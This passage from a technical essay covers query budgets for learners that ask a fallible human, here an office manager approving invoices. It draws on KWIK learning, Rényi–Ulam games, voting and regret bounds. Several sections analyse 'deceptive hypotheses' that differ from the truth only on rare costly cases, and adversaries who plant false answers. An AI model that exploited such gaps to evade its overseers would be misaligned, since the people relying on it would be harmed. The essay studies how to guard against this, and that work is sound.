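No algorithm can avoid this multiplication in general. Diuk and colleagues prove that choosing among k probabilistic models can require on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) queries, where ε is the tolerance and δ is the probability of failure. Their proof constructs a sequence of inputs that forces the learner to eliminate the k − 1 wrong models one by one. Each elimination is as hard as telling which of two slot machines pays out more often.

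The calculation with weights has the same form. To keep the total risk at δ, the learner must set α to about δ/k, so ruling out each rival takes ln(k/δ) nats of evidence. Near an error rate of one half, a disputed question yields about 2(1 − 2η)² nats. For k rivals, the total number of disputed questions is about k ln(k/δ) divided by 2(1 − 2η)², which is the bound of Diuk and colleagues with 1 − 2η in place of ε.

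### The expected number of wrong answers

A learner that asks n questions receives nη wrong answers on average, even if the errors aren't independent. If the error rate varies between questions, the designer can add up the rates instead. Ruling out the 1,000 rivals at an error rate of 10% would result in about 750 wrong answers.

Those answers don't by themselves threaten the true hypothesis, as long as η never exceeds η̂. But if the program carries out whatever the manager answers, it also carries out her 750 mistakes. Suppose a deceptive hypothesis disputes only fraudulent demands. If the manager never errs, its first attempt exposes it and the company pays no fraudulent demands. With a 10% error rate, the company pays 0.75 fraudulent demands on average before the learner rules the hypothesis out, and with a 30% error rate it pays 10.5. Her error rate might also exceed the assumed one on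 any extra query.

A designer can use the formula to set a query budget. If the company can tolerate five wrong answers and the error rate is 10%, the learner can ask about 50 questions, enough to rule out six rivals of this kind. Reducing the error rate to 1% cuts the expected number of wrong answers per rival by a factor of about 25, because the learner needs fewer answers and a smaller share of them are wrong.

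### Small shifts in probability

When the true hypothesis is random, as it is for an imitator, a deceptive hypothesis can differ from it by a small change in a probability. Suppose the manager pays a certain kind of invoice half the time, and a rival policy would pay it 60% of the time. Each answer gives about 0.02 nats of evidence against the rival on average, so reducing its odds to 10⁻⁵ takes about 560 answers. If the rival would pay 51% of the time, it takes about 58,000, because a difference one tenth as large gives about one hundredth as much evidence per answer.

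Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator also asks less often when the disagreement is smaller. Its query probability θ is 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so the two rivals last for about 5,600 and 5.8 million decisions. This helps explain why Theorem 1 bounds the expected sum of θ³. That sum is a little under 6 for either rival, even though the smaller shift causes a hundred times as many queries.

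Christiano had such shifts in mind when he discussed random humans in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He conjectured, without giving a derivation, that the number of queries would grow as (ε/δ)², with ε and δ as in Kosoy's algorithm. If he is right, a ratio of 1,000 would require roughly a million queries, and a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, which he thought quite possible, would require roughly 2²⁰⁰.

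Another participant doubted that results for deterministic humans would carry over so easily, because a sequence of probabilities can tend to zero and still have an infinite sum, which is impossible if every term is 0 or 1.

The bound of Diuk and colleagues fixes a tolerance in advance and ignores any smaller disagreement, so it doesn't settle the conjecture. With a fixed tolerance, the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of rivals. A designer who can say which shifts are too small to matter therefore has a proven bound for a finite list of rivals. Choosing a tolerance may be hard when a single error is very costly. A tolerance of one percentage point could let the program pay the €90,000 demand one time in a hundred without asking.

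### Selective sampling from a noisy expert

In selective sampling, questions arrive one at a time and the learner decides which answers to request. Li and colleagues asked in 2008 whether anyone could modify such methods to meet the KWIK criteria. Later work has come close for learners that need to find the more likely answer but not its exact probability.

Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, describe each question by d numbers and assume that the probability of a "yes" is a linear function of them. The margin of a question is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, so a margin of 0.4 means an error rate of 30%. The learner estimates the margin and calculates a limit on how far off the estimate could be. It asks whenever that limit is too large for it to tell which answer is more likely.

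Their main theorem limits regret, which is the number of extra errors the learner makes compared with someone who always gives the more likely answer. Their lemmas show something stronger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never gives the less likely answer on any question it chooses not to ask about. This rules out confident mistakes, even if an adversary picks each question in response to what the learner has done. Over T questions, the number of queries is at most

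$$T_\varepsilon + O\!\left(\frac{d^2 \log^2(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where T_ε is the number of questions with a margin of ε or less.

The result still falls short of a KWIK guarantee because the number of queries has no fixed limit. It grows slowly with T, and an adversary can add any number of questions on which the human is close to guessing. The constants in the proof are also large. With ten features, error rates always below 30% and δ = 1%, they allow the learner to ask about every invoice until it has seen nearly seven million. The bound shows how the number of queries grows with d and ε, but the designer would need a trial to find the actual number.

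*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to general classes of hypotheses and to questions with more than two possible answers. Its query bound depends on the eluder dimension of the class. This is the length of the longest sequence of questions where, for each question, some hypothesis nearly matches the truth on all the earlier questions but clearly differs from it on that one.

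For a finite list of N hypotheses, the eluder dimension is at most N − 1. If every margin is above ε, the number of queries is then at most about N log N/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. This is close to the bound that Diuk and colleagues found by a different method. Sekhari and colleagues also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. In one of their examples, with √T hypotheses, any learner that makes fewer than √T queries has regret of at least √T in some case.

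Their main result bounds total regret. When there are two possible answers, their proof also shows that, with high probability, the learner makes no mistakes on the questions it doesn't ask about. With a finite list and a fixed minimum margin, this is nearly a KWIK guarantee, because the query bound depends on the number of rounds only through logarithms.

The "right" answer here is the one the human gives more often, so if the manager pays most duplicate invoices, the learner will confidently pay them all. Both learners also act on their own best guess even when they ask, and the answer only improves later guesses. A safe invoice program would have to hold the payment until the answer arrives.

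Sekhari and colleagues apply the same query rule to imitation, where each action affects what happens next. They prove that when the expert's recommendations are noisy, learning only from recorded demonstrations can require on the order of 2^H of them for an episode of H steps, or about a billion for 30 steps. A learner that can ask the expert questions along the way avoids this exponential growth. It also needs the expert to be reliable only in the situations that would arise if someone always took the expert's most likely action. A human driver, for example, may know what to do in ordinary traffic but not in an emergency that a careful driver would never have caused.

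In tests on balancing a pole on a moving cart, the algorithm performed as well as learners that ask at every step, and it made far fewer queries. Its stated guarantee for imitation limits total loss over all episodes. This is not a KWIK guarantee, because the learner acts before deciding whether to ask, and the expert's answer can't undo that action.

### Limiting total mistakes instead

A learner that may make some mistakes can cope with noise at a much lower cost. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023), in *Robust Online Classification*, study a learner that must predict every answer and then sees a noisy version of it. They score the learner on the true answers, which it never sees. An adversary picks the questions, and may also vary the error rate from one question to the next, up to a limit η that the learner knows. They cite a result from 2009 that, for a list of N hypotheses, some learner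 makes at most

$$\frac{\log N}{1-2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

mistakes on average, however long it runs. The fraction equals 2.5 log N at an error rate of 10%, 12 log N at 30% and 200 log N at 45%. Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound, 8 log N/(1 − 2η)², by a method that also covers other kinds of noise.

This learner keeps receiving wrong answers in proportion to the number of questions, but it eventually stops making mistakes of its own. The bound on its mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses, whereas a learner that must avoid every confident mistake may have to rule out each rival hypothesis separately. But the bound limits only the total number of mistakes, so it is not a KWIK guarantee.

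More recent work on learners that can abstain has the same limitation. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents an efficient algorithm whose number of queries grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is now the excess error rate. The algorithm does not assume that hard questions are rare, and it abstains only on questions where the human's answer is nearly random. Its guarantee concerns the overall error rate, which a deceptive hypothesis that is wrong on one question in a million would hardly change.

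## Budgeting queries when errors follow no pattern

The query counts for random errors depend on the office manager's mistakes being independent. They no longer apply if someone picks invoices to fool her, or if she happens to be wrong exactly where two hypotheses differ. If she gives at most k wrong answers in total, a designer can still get a guarantee, even when those answers fall where they do the most harm.

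*Optimal Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Faulty Oracles* (DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani, 2024) describes a case where a fixed limit k on the number of false answers makes sense. A company puts each question to a new person, and a competitor has planted some people in the crowd to give false answers. The competitor can plant only so many people, so the number of false answers stays limited however many questions the company asks. A fixed k is harder to justify when one manager answers questions for years. Assuming a fixed k does make the guarantee certain, whereas assuming independent errors always leaves some chance of failure.

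### Finding a number when some answers are lies

Mathematicians study this kind of problem as a Rényi–Ulam game. In the version Stanisław Ulam described in his autobiography, one player thinks of a number between 1 and N, and the other tries to find it with yes/no questions. The first player may lie up to k times. If N is a million and there are no lies, 20 questions are enough, because each can rule out about half of the remaining numbers.

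A simple way to handle lies is to repeat each question until one answer has come up k + 1 times. That answer must be true, since a false one would take k + 1 lies. The 20 questions then require 20(k + 1) true answers and at most k lies, for a total of at most 41 answers if k is 1 and 83 if k is 3.

A counting argument gives the fewest questions that could possibly work. With q questions and at most one lie, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each place the lie could fall. Two numbers must never produce the same sequence, and only 2^q sequences exist, so N(q + 1) can't exceed 2^q. For up to k lies the condition is

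$$N \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{q}{i} \;\le\; 2^q.$$

| Lies allowed | Fewest questions for a million numbers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 33 |

Andrzej Pelc proved in 1987 that 25 questions are enough for one lie, and later strategies use the fewest possible questions for two and three lies. Each extra lie adds only four or five questions.

The invoice program can't do this well because it can only ask about the invoices that arrive, and those may not include one that splits its hypotheses in half.

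Even in a game, a learner needs more questions when it can ask only certain kinds. DePavia and colleagues let the learner ask only whether two items belong to the same group. Sorting 100 items into five groups then takes up to 390 questions if every answer is right. Each wrong answer that the method must tolerate adds on the order of 120 questions. If the person gives the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated, exact sorting is impossible even with a small number of errors.

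### Dropping a hypothesis after k + 1 contradictions

Strict elimination removes a hypothesis at its first contradiction. To tolerate k wrong answers, the learner can instead drop a hypothesis only after k + 1 answers have contradicted it. The learner still asks whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree.

The true hypothesis always stays, because only wrong answers contradict it and there are at most k of those.

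To limit the number of queries, charge each one to a remaining hypothesis that its answer contradicts. There is always at least one, because the learner asks only when some remaining hypotheses predict yes and others no. Each of the N − 1 false hypotheses can take at most k + 1 charges before the learner drops it. The true hypothesis can take at most k. The total number of queries is therefore at most

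$$(N-1)(k+1) + k \;=\; N(k+1) - 1.$$

With 100 hypotheses and three wrong answers, this is 99 × 4 + 3 = 399 queries, compared with 99 if the human never errs. A Rényi–Ulam questioner with 100 numbers and three lies needs at most 31 questions, even by simply repeating each question.

A learner that must never be wrong can't improve on this rule. Any hypothesis with k or fewer contradictions could still be true, so when two of them disagree, either prediction could be wrong.

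The worst case can also happen. Suppose exactly one of 100 suppliers is a fraud. Under each hypothesis, a different supplier is the fraud and only that supplier's invoices should be refused. When the manager pays an invoice, her answer contradicts only the hypothesis that its sender is the fraud. If she wrongly pays the fraud three times, and then correctly pays four invoices from each honest supplier, the program asks all 399 questions.

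A fourth wrong answer could remove the true hypothesis, and, as with strict elimination, the program would give no warning. The limit k also has to cover every wrong answer she will ever give to a query. If she pays the same kind of duplicate invoice each time, her wrong answers will eventually exceed any limit.

### When errors are a fixed share of the answers

More queries usually mean more errors. To stay within three errors on 399 queries, the manager has to be right more than 99% of the time, and a larger k would also allow more queries. Suppose that up to a fraction η of her answers are wrong, so that Q queries can produce ηQ errors. Putting k = ηQ into the bound gives Q ≤ N(ηQ + 1) − 1, which rearranges to

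$$Q\,(1 - N\eta) \;\le\; N - 1.$$

This limits Q only if η is below 1/N. With 100 hypotheses, the limit is 198 queries at an error rate of 0.5% and 990 at 0.9%. At 1% there is no limit. With a million hypotheses, the manager would have to be wrong less than once in a million answers for any limit to apply.

The example of the 100 suppliers shows that a cleverer proof would not help. If they all send invoices equally often and the manager pays every one, she is right 99% of the time. But whichever supplier is the fraud, her answers contradict each hypothesis once in every hundred invoices. The program can therefore never learn from her answers who the fraud is, and it has to keep asking about every invoice.

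If her errors fell at random at the same 1% rate, she would refuse nearly all the fraud's invoices, and a learner that lowers weights would need only about 300 queries. The bounds in the previous section therefore depend on the errors being independent as well as on the error rate, so a designer who has measured only an average rate can't use them.

Being free to choose the questions helps here too. Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler proved in 1992 that a Rényi–Ulam questioner can find the number as long as less than a third of the answers are lies, however large N is. At one third the questioner can fail, because when three numbers are left, the liar can make each answer contradict just one of them and spread the contradictions evenly.

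### When no hypothesis is exactly right

So far we have assumed that the true hypothesis is on the list. Szita and Szepesvári dropped this assumption in a model they called agnostic KWIK learning. The learner still has to be accurate whenever it predicts, but it can't be more accurate than its hypotheses allow. Its permitted error therefore has to grow with D, the largest error that the best hypothesis makes on any input.

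Suppose the program predicts the deposit the manager will approve for each order, and the best rule on its list is always within D = €50 of the right amount. If the program is given D and the manager answers correctly, enumeration still works with two changes. The program drops a rule only when the rule misses by more than €50. If the remaining predictions lie within €100 of each other, it gives the midpoint between the lowest and highest, and otherwise it asks the manager. No amount can be within €50 of two predictions more than €100 apart, so each query removes at least one rule. The program again needs at most N − 1 queries, and every prediction it gives is within €100, or 2D, of the right amount.

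No learner can guarantee a smaller error with a limited number of queries. Suppose one rule always predicts €450, another always predicts €550, and the good rule is never off by more than €50. Every right answer so far has been €500, so either rule could be the good one. The next answer could be €400 if the first rule is good, or €600 if the second is. Any prediction could therefore be wrong by at least €100, so a learner that guarantees a smaller error has to ask. If the answer is €500 again, both rules remain possible, and the learner may have to keep asking forever.

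Szita and Szepesvári also show that an efficient learner of this kind still gives efficient reinforcement learning, in which a program uses its model of the environment to choose actions.

A distance like D doesn't help with yes/no answers, because a rule that is wrong even once is off by the maximum amount. The usual substitute is to count exceptions. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) calls a sequence of answers "k-realizable" if some hypothesis disagrees with at most k of them. The elimination rule keeps that hypothesis, and the bound of N(k + 1) − 1 queries still holds.

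But the learner can now be confidently wrong. Suppose the order rule is the best on the list, and its exceptions are invoices for orders the company has cancelled. The manager correctly refuses these invoices, but the program counts her refusals as contradictions, as it would mistakes. Once only the order rule remains, the program pays the next such invoice without asking. The guarantee against confident errors therefore holds only if the rule is exactly right and the k contradictions come from the human's mistakes.

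### Learners that may make a few mistakes

Permitting some wrong predictions can also reduce the number of queries. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) allows a KWIK learner m mistakes and assumes that every answer it receives is correct. When one mistake is allowed, the learner counts how many remaining hypotheses predict each label. It asks if the smaller group has at least √N hypotheses, and otherwise predicts the majority label.

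Before the first mistake, every query removes at least √N hypotheses, so there can be at most √N queries. A mistake means that the small side was right, which leaves fewer than √N hypotheses for ordinary enumeration. The total is at most 2√N queries. For m mistakes it is (m + 1)N^(1/(m+1)), which falls quickly for a million hypotheses:

| Mistakes allowed | Queries at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
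| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

The saving is dangerous here because it depends on trusting large majorities. When the fraudulent supplier's first invoice arrives, 99 of the 100 hypotheses predict "pay" and only the true one predicts "refuse", so the learner pays the invoice. Paying it is the single mistake that the theorem allows.

Some problems let the designer decide which way the mistakes go. Suppose an invoice is suspect if it shows any of certain warning signs, but the learner doesn't know which of n possible signs matter. One of the algorithms of Sayedi and colleagues works as follows:

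- If the invoice shows a sign known to matter, call it suspect.
- If all its signs are known to be harmless, call it good.
- If exactly one sign is undecided and none is known to matter, ask.
- If two or more are undecided and none is known to matter, call it suspect.

The algorithm makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it makes at most n − 2M queries. It calls an invoice good only when it is certain the invoice is good, so all its mistakes are false alarms. A company could accept these if they only delay payments. The manager's answers still have to be right, because one wrong answer could make the algorithm permanently treat a dangerous sign as harmless.

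In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) find the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for each class of hypotheses when the labels are right. For a given allowance of mistakes, their measure gives the smallest number of rounds on which a deterministic learner must err or abstain in the worst case. It also applies to infinite classes, although the number may then be infinite.

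Zhang and Chaudhuri then let the labels depart from the best hypothesis on up to k questions. For some finite classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often can be forced to make at least k mistakes. They count a mistake whenever a prediction differs from the label that follows, even if that label is one of the departures. For example, they count one if the program refuses a fraudulent invoice that the manager would have paid. The elimination rule makes no mistakes when judged against the best hypothesis. On their count, it makes at most k if each departure comes up only once, which matches their lower bound.

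### Abstaining when someone adds unusual questions

A deceptive hypothesis can do harm only when an unusual question comes up, and an attacker might supply one. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* studies a stream of ordinary random questions to which an adversary adds any number of others. The added questions are correctly labeled, but the learner is never told which ones they are. The learner is penalized for every wrong prediction and for abstaining on ordinary questions, but not for abstaining on added ones.

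When the labels are correct, this scoring allows error bounds close to those for purely random data, even though the adversary can add any number of questions. The invoice program could ask about every strange invoice and lose points only for needless questions about ordinary ones, but the manager would still have to answer every question.

The thesis extends the analysis to noisy labels, but only for threshold rules, such as "pay any invoice under €1,000", and for random noise. The main difficulty is deciding when the learner should update, since any single label may be wrong. The result covers adversarial questions with random errors, but not an adversary who also chooses which answers are wrong.

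In *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017), a wrong prediction adds 1 to the learner's loss and an abstention adds a fixed amount c. The learner sees the right label only when it predicts. Over T rounds with K candidate strategies, its expected total loss exceeds that of the best strategy by at most √(2(c² + 1)T log K), which is about 305 for 10,000 rounds, 100 strategies and c = 0.1. This learner has to risk errors to learn, so it is a poor model for a program that asks a human for help in order to avoid errors.

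### Soft updates and regret

To use the elimination rule, the learner must know k. A soft update lowers the weight of a contradicted hypothesis without removing it, so the learner doesn't need a fixed limit on wrong answers. The likelihood updates described earlier are soft updates that assume an error rate. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that makes no assumption about how often or where the human errs.

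Their learner has R candidate reward functions, each of which scores every possible answer to every question. In each round the learner answers, and then sees an answer from a human demonstrator. It never finds out whether its own answer was right. If the demonstrator is always right, it can delete any reward function that counts the demonstration as wrong. For demonstrators who make mistakes, it uses a softer rule:

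$$w(r) \;\leftarrow\; w(r)\,(1+\gamma)^{\,r(x,*)-r(x,\hat y)}\,(1-\gamma)^{\,r(x,*)-r(x,y)}.$$

Here x is the question, ŷ the learner's answer, y the demonstrator's answer and r(x,∗) the highest score of any answer under r. The step size γ lies between 0 and 1. If answers are either right or wrong, the rule multiplies the weight of r by 1 + γ when the learner's answer is wrong under r, and by 1 − γ when the demonstrator's answer is wrong under r.

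Suppose γ is 0.1, the learner charges an invoice to Sales Europe, and the manager charges it to Sales Asia. A reward function that accepts only Asia gains 10%, one that accepts only Europe loses 10%, and one that accepts either stays the same.

The learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong, but the increase limits how often it can fail by the standard of any reward function that might be the true one. The learner always gives the answer with the most weighted support, which keeps the total weight from rising. If it kept failing by one function's standard, that function's weight would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible.

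The increase also deals with a problem that elimination can't solve. If a question may have several right answers, a reward function that accepts every answer fits any demonstration, so elimination never removes it. Joshi and colleagues show that a learner that maximizes likelihood can therefore fail with only two candidate reward functions and a perfect demonstrator. A cautious learner could avoid this by acting only on answers that every remaining candidate accepts, and asking for help otherwise.

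Let M be the number of wrong answers the demonstrator gives. For right-or-wrong answers, their Theorem 5 limits the learner's own mistakes to

$$(1+2\gamma)\,M + \frac{\log_2 R}{\gamma}.$$

A larger γ reduces the second term but makes the learner more sensitive to the demonstrator's errors. The best γ is about √(log₂R / 2M), which limits the learner's extra mistakes to about 2√(2M log₂R). Since M can't exceed the number of rounds T, this regret is at most of order √(T log R).

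If the manager gets 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong and there are 100 candidates, the learner makes at most about 103 more mistakes than she does. Choosing γ well requires a rough estimate of M, but a poor estimate only weakens the bound. The manager has to answer every question, however, so the learner doesn't save her any work.

*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) applies the same method to a program that must keep producing new, valid sentences of an unknown language. With N candidate languages, M invalid examples and a step size of 1/2, the program makes at most 2(M + log₂N) mistakes. For N = 100 and M = 3, that is at most 19 mistakes, compared with 399 queries for the elimination rule.

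A similar result holds for ordinary yes/no classification. *Bounds on the price of feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2024) cites a proof that k wrong labels raise the best possible mistake limit from B to at most 4.4035(B + k). With 100 hypotheses, B is at most 6, so the best learner makes at most 39 mistakes when three labels are wrong.

### Why a regret bound does not exclude a catastrophe

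All these limits count mistakes the learner has already acted on. Even if the manager never errs, Joshi and colleagues' learner may make up to log₂R mistakes, which is six for 100 candidates. Any of the six could be the €90,000 payment. In *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) similarly objects that the bounds in standard theories of learning aren't good enough when a single wrong prediction can be catastrophic.

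A long run without mistakes doesn't help either. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with two languages that share a million sentences, or any other finite number. A program can produce these without error, but once they run out it has to guess which language is right. It makes at most one mistake, which can come after a million correct outputs. A deceptive hypothesis creates the same situation.

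Giving costly errors more weight doesn't remove the problem. The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the designer could let 1 stand for €90,000 and scale smaller losses in proportion. But the term log₂R/γ is then also in units of €90,000. With 100 candidates, that term exceeds six units for any permitted step size, so the bound still allows the company to lose several payments of that size.

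A learner can combine soft updates with asking before it acts. Suppose it starts with 100 equally weighted hypotheses, uses likelihood updates with an assumed error rate of 10%, and receives at most three wrong answers. Each wrong answer multiplies a rival's odds against the true hypothesis by at most 9, so the true hypothesis's weight never falls below 1/(1 + 99 × 9³), or about 1.39 × 10⁻⁵. If the threshold α is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, the true hypothesis always stays in the plausible set, whichever answers are wrong.

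The same charging argument limits the number of queries. A rival is no longer plausible once answers have contradicted it six more times than they have contradicted the truth. Since at most three answers are wrong, nine contradictions always remove a rival. The learner therefore needs at most 99 × 9 + 3 = 894 queries, a little more than twice the limit for elimination. It may need more queries than elimination, but it can restore a hypothesis's weight after a mistake, as long as it is still asking questions on which that hypothesis and its rivals disagree.

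## Re-asking, adding humans and correcting answers

The query budgets so far take each of the manager's answers as it comes. A designer can also check an answer before it changes the hypothesis weights. The available checks catch different errors:

| Check | What it costs | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again | More answers, spaced far enough apart for her to forget | Random slips | Persistent errors |
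| Ask several people and take the majority | More answers and more people | Random slips, and errors that only one person makes | Errors that most of them share |
| Send the harder questions to an expert | The expert's time, and learning which questions those are | Errors that the expert wouldn't make | The expert's own errors |
| Correct the answer by a learned rule | Outcomes known from another source | Predictable errors | Unpredictable errors, and errors on questions whose outcome never comes out |
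| Allow withdrawals, or wait for confirmation | A full record, and more queries | Errors that someone notices later | Errors that nobody notices |

### Asking again and taking a vote

If three people each answer wrongly 10% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that at least two err and the majority is wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. With five people, the majority is wrong 0.86% of the time. The learner can also ask two people and turn to a third only if they disagree, which gives the same result as asking all three but takes 2.18 answers per question on average.

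Voting helps most when the program carries out the answers. In the earlier example with a 10% error rate, ruling out one deceptive hypothesis took 7.5 queries, and the manager gave 0.75 wrong answers. If a vote of three settles each query, about 4.2 queries are enough, with 0.12 wrong results. The humans give 9.2 answers in total instead of 7.5, about a quarter more, and the company pays about a sixth as many fraudulent demands.

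Now suppose that 2% of questions mislead everyone, while each person's overall error rate is still 10%:

| People voting | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if 2% of questions mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 2.1% |

Adding more people never brings the last column below 2%. Such a floor is realistic, since Totakura and colleagues' ten crowd workers all mislabelled the same 3% of the news articles.

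Asking one person repeatedly cannot lower the error rate as far, because it leaves all her persistent errors in place. If a manager gets the same quarter of the queries wrong every time and slips on 7% of the rest, asking her three times and taking the majority answer lowers her error rate from 30% to 26%.

A majority vote makes answers less accurate on questions that most people get wrong. In the trial run, the manager was wrong on 60% of urgent demands and 20% of other queries. If two colleagues with the same error rates voted alongside the manager, and all three erred independently, the majority would be wrong on 65% of urgent demands and 10% of other queries. The average error rate would fall from 30% to 24%, so the vote would look like an improvement. But a deceptive hypothesis that differs from the truth only on urgent demands would gain weight faster than it did with the manager alone.

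### How much agreement is worth

The learner could count every answer separately instead of taking a vote. With an assumed error rate of 10%, each answer multiplies the odds by 9, so three matching answers multiply them by 729. That is far too much if 2% of questions mislead everyone. In that case, all three people are right on 76% of questions and all three are wrong on 2.05%, so their agreement should multiply the odds by only 37. Agreement among ten people should multiply them by even less, about 21, because at least one of the ten usually errs on an ordinary question, while all ten always agree on a misleading one.

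Overcounting also breaks the guarantee that the truth stays plausible, which holds only if a rival's odds never rise on average. In this example, one answer per question multiplies the rival's odds by exactly 1 on average. Counting three answers separately multiplies them by about 15 on average, because the rival gains a factor of 729 on each misleading question. Treating the vote as a single answer, with η̂ set to the vote's error rate (here 3.9%), is safer. Even this works only if misleading questions occur at random, since a rival that differs from the truth only on those questions gains from every vote on them.

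Shared errors can be common. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested two AI agents that sorted the same 82,332 cases, each wrong on 19% to 20% of them. Both were wrong on 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. When one agent was wrong, the other was also wrong about 69% of the time. The agents agreed in 57% of the cases the combined system got wrong, so asking for help only when they disagreed would have missed most of its errors. Pairs of humans may share more or fewer errors, but a designer can run the same comparison on any set of test questions with known answers.

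*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly models the bias that reviewers share. The system holds a provisional answer and jointly tracks whether that answer is right and whether a bias is pushing reviewers toward or away from it. At each step, the system can accept the answer, have someone inspect it, get a fresh answer, refer the case to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved.

Suppose the held answer to an urgent demand is "pay", and an unbiased inspector judges held answers correctly 90% of the time. If the answer is right and nobody is biased, an inspector approves it with probability 90%. If it is wrong but urgency biases people strongly enough, an inspector may also approve it with probability 90%. The learner then can't tell these two cases apart, however many approvals it gets. Yang and colleagues call this aliasing, and they prove that a learner that ignores the bias can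 become arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer. In this example, such a learner would multiply its odds that "pay" is right by 9 after each approval.

A new answer can help if the bias affects it less. In the same example, a new person with a weaker bias might say "pay" 90% of the time under the first explanation and 23% under the second. One more "pay" would then favour the first explanation by a factor of 3.9, more than any number of inspections could.

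In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, tracking correctness and bias jointly reduced expected loss by 4.65% compared with tracking them separately. Planning several checks ahead instead of one reduced it by 10.05%. These gains are modest, and they require the designer to list the biases and know roughly how strong each one is. A bias missing from the list could make a deceptive hypothesis look correct.

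### People of unequal quality

Adding weaker judges to a strong one can make the combined answer less accurate. Suppose the manager is wrong 5% of the time, an accountant 10% and a clerk 40%, all independently. A majority vote is wrong 6.1% of the time, so the company would do better to ask only the manager. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* cites the same pattern in tests of visual perception and in cancer diagnosis. Groups whose members had similar ability outperformed their best member, while groups whose members had very unequal ability did worse than their best member.

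A learner that knows each person's error rate e can avoid this by weighting each answer by the factor (1 − e)/e. Here the factors are 19, 9 and 1.5. The manager's answer then outweighs the other two even when they agree on a different answer, because 19 is greater than 9 × 1.5 = 13.5.

If nobody knows the error rates, the learner can sometimes work them out from how often people agree. *Vector Prism* (2025), a paper on animating graphics, gives the formula for judges whose errors are independent. For yes/no questions, if two people have error rates e₁ and e₂ and agree on a fraction A of questions, then

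$$2A_{12} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

Suppose the manager and the accountant agree on 86% of invoices, the manager and the clerk on 68%, and the accountant and the clerk on 66%. The left-hand sides are 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32. Multiplying the two that involve the manager and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.72 × 0.36/0.32 = 0.81 for her, so her error rate is 5%. The accountant's is 10% and the clerk's is 30%. The designer can calculate these rates without knowing any of the right answers, but error rates of 95%, 90% and 70% would produce the same agreement, so the designer still has to assume that at least one of the three people is right more often than not.

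*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) allows each person to wrongly say yes at one rate and wrongly say no at another. Three people are enough to recover all the rates if their errors are independent given the right answer. Two are enough if the designer can split the questions into two groups so that "yes" is the right answer more often in one group than in the other. One person's answers generally aren't enough, however many she gives.

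Estimating how often each person misses true cases and how often they raise false alarms can work much better than counting votes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the right labels. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates both error rates for each person from everyone's answers, recovered 88.1%.

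All these methods fail badly when people share errors. Suppose the manager and her deputy learned the job together and are wrong on the same 15% of invoices, while the clerk errs independently on 5%. The manager and deputy always agree with each other, and each agrees with the clerk on 81.5% of invoices. The formula then puts the error rate at zero for the manager and deputy and 18.5% for the clerk. The learner would give the least weight to the clerk, who is the most accurate of the three and whose objections are the only sign that the other two are wrong.

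Hanada and Futami tested their method on photographs each labelled by three people, whose errors were not guaranteed to be independent. Adjusting a model's probabilities to match the average human response reduced their average error against those responses from 2.8 to 0.5 percentage points, but made them worse when measured against the reference labels. Correcting for the estimated error rates improved them against the reference labels, so the method can work even when its assumptions are in doubt. A designer would still need some reference answers to check whether it had worked.

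### A cheap helper and an expert

*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) studies a learner that can ask a cheap, fallible labeler, such as a medical resident, or an expensive expert, such as a physician. Like the invoice program, the learner asks only when the rules that still look plausible disagree, and it then has to decide whom to ask.

A learner can learn where the resident and the physician differ, and ask the resident everywhere else. But whenever it misses a difference, it treats the resident's mistake as the physician's answer, and collecting more data this way doesn't remove the bias. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore strictly limit missed differences, and minimize calls to the physician only within that limit. They also train the predictor of differences only on questions still in dispute, because the learner won't ask about the others.

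The final rule is provably almost as accurate, by the physician's standard, as the best rule in the class. How much the method reduces queries to the physician depends on the resident. In one example with d features, the main term in the number of queries falls from order d^1.5 to order d, a tenfold reduction for 100 features. If the resident makes mistakes mainly near the boundary between yes and no, the reduction disappears as learning proceeds, because the cases still in dispute are also near that boundary. In the worst case, there is no reduction.

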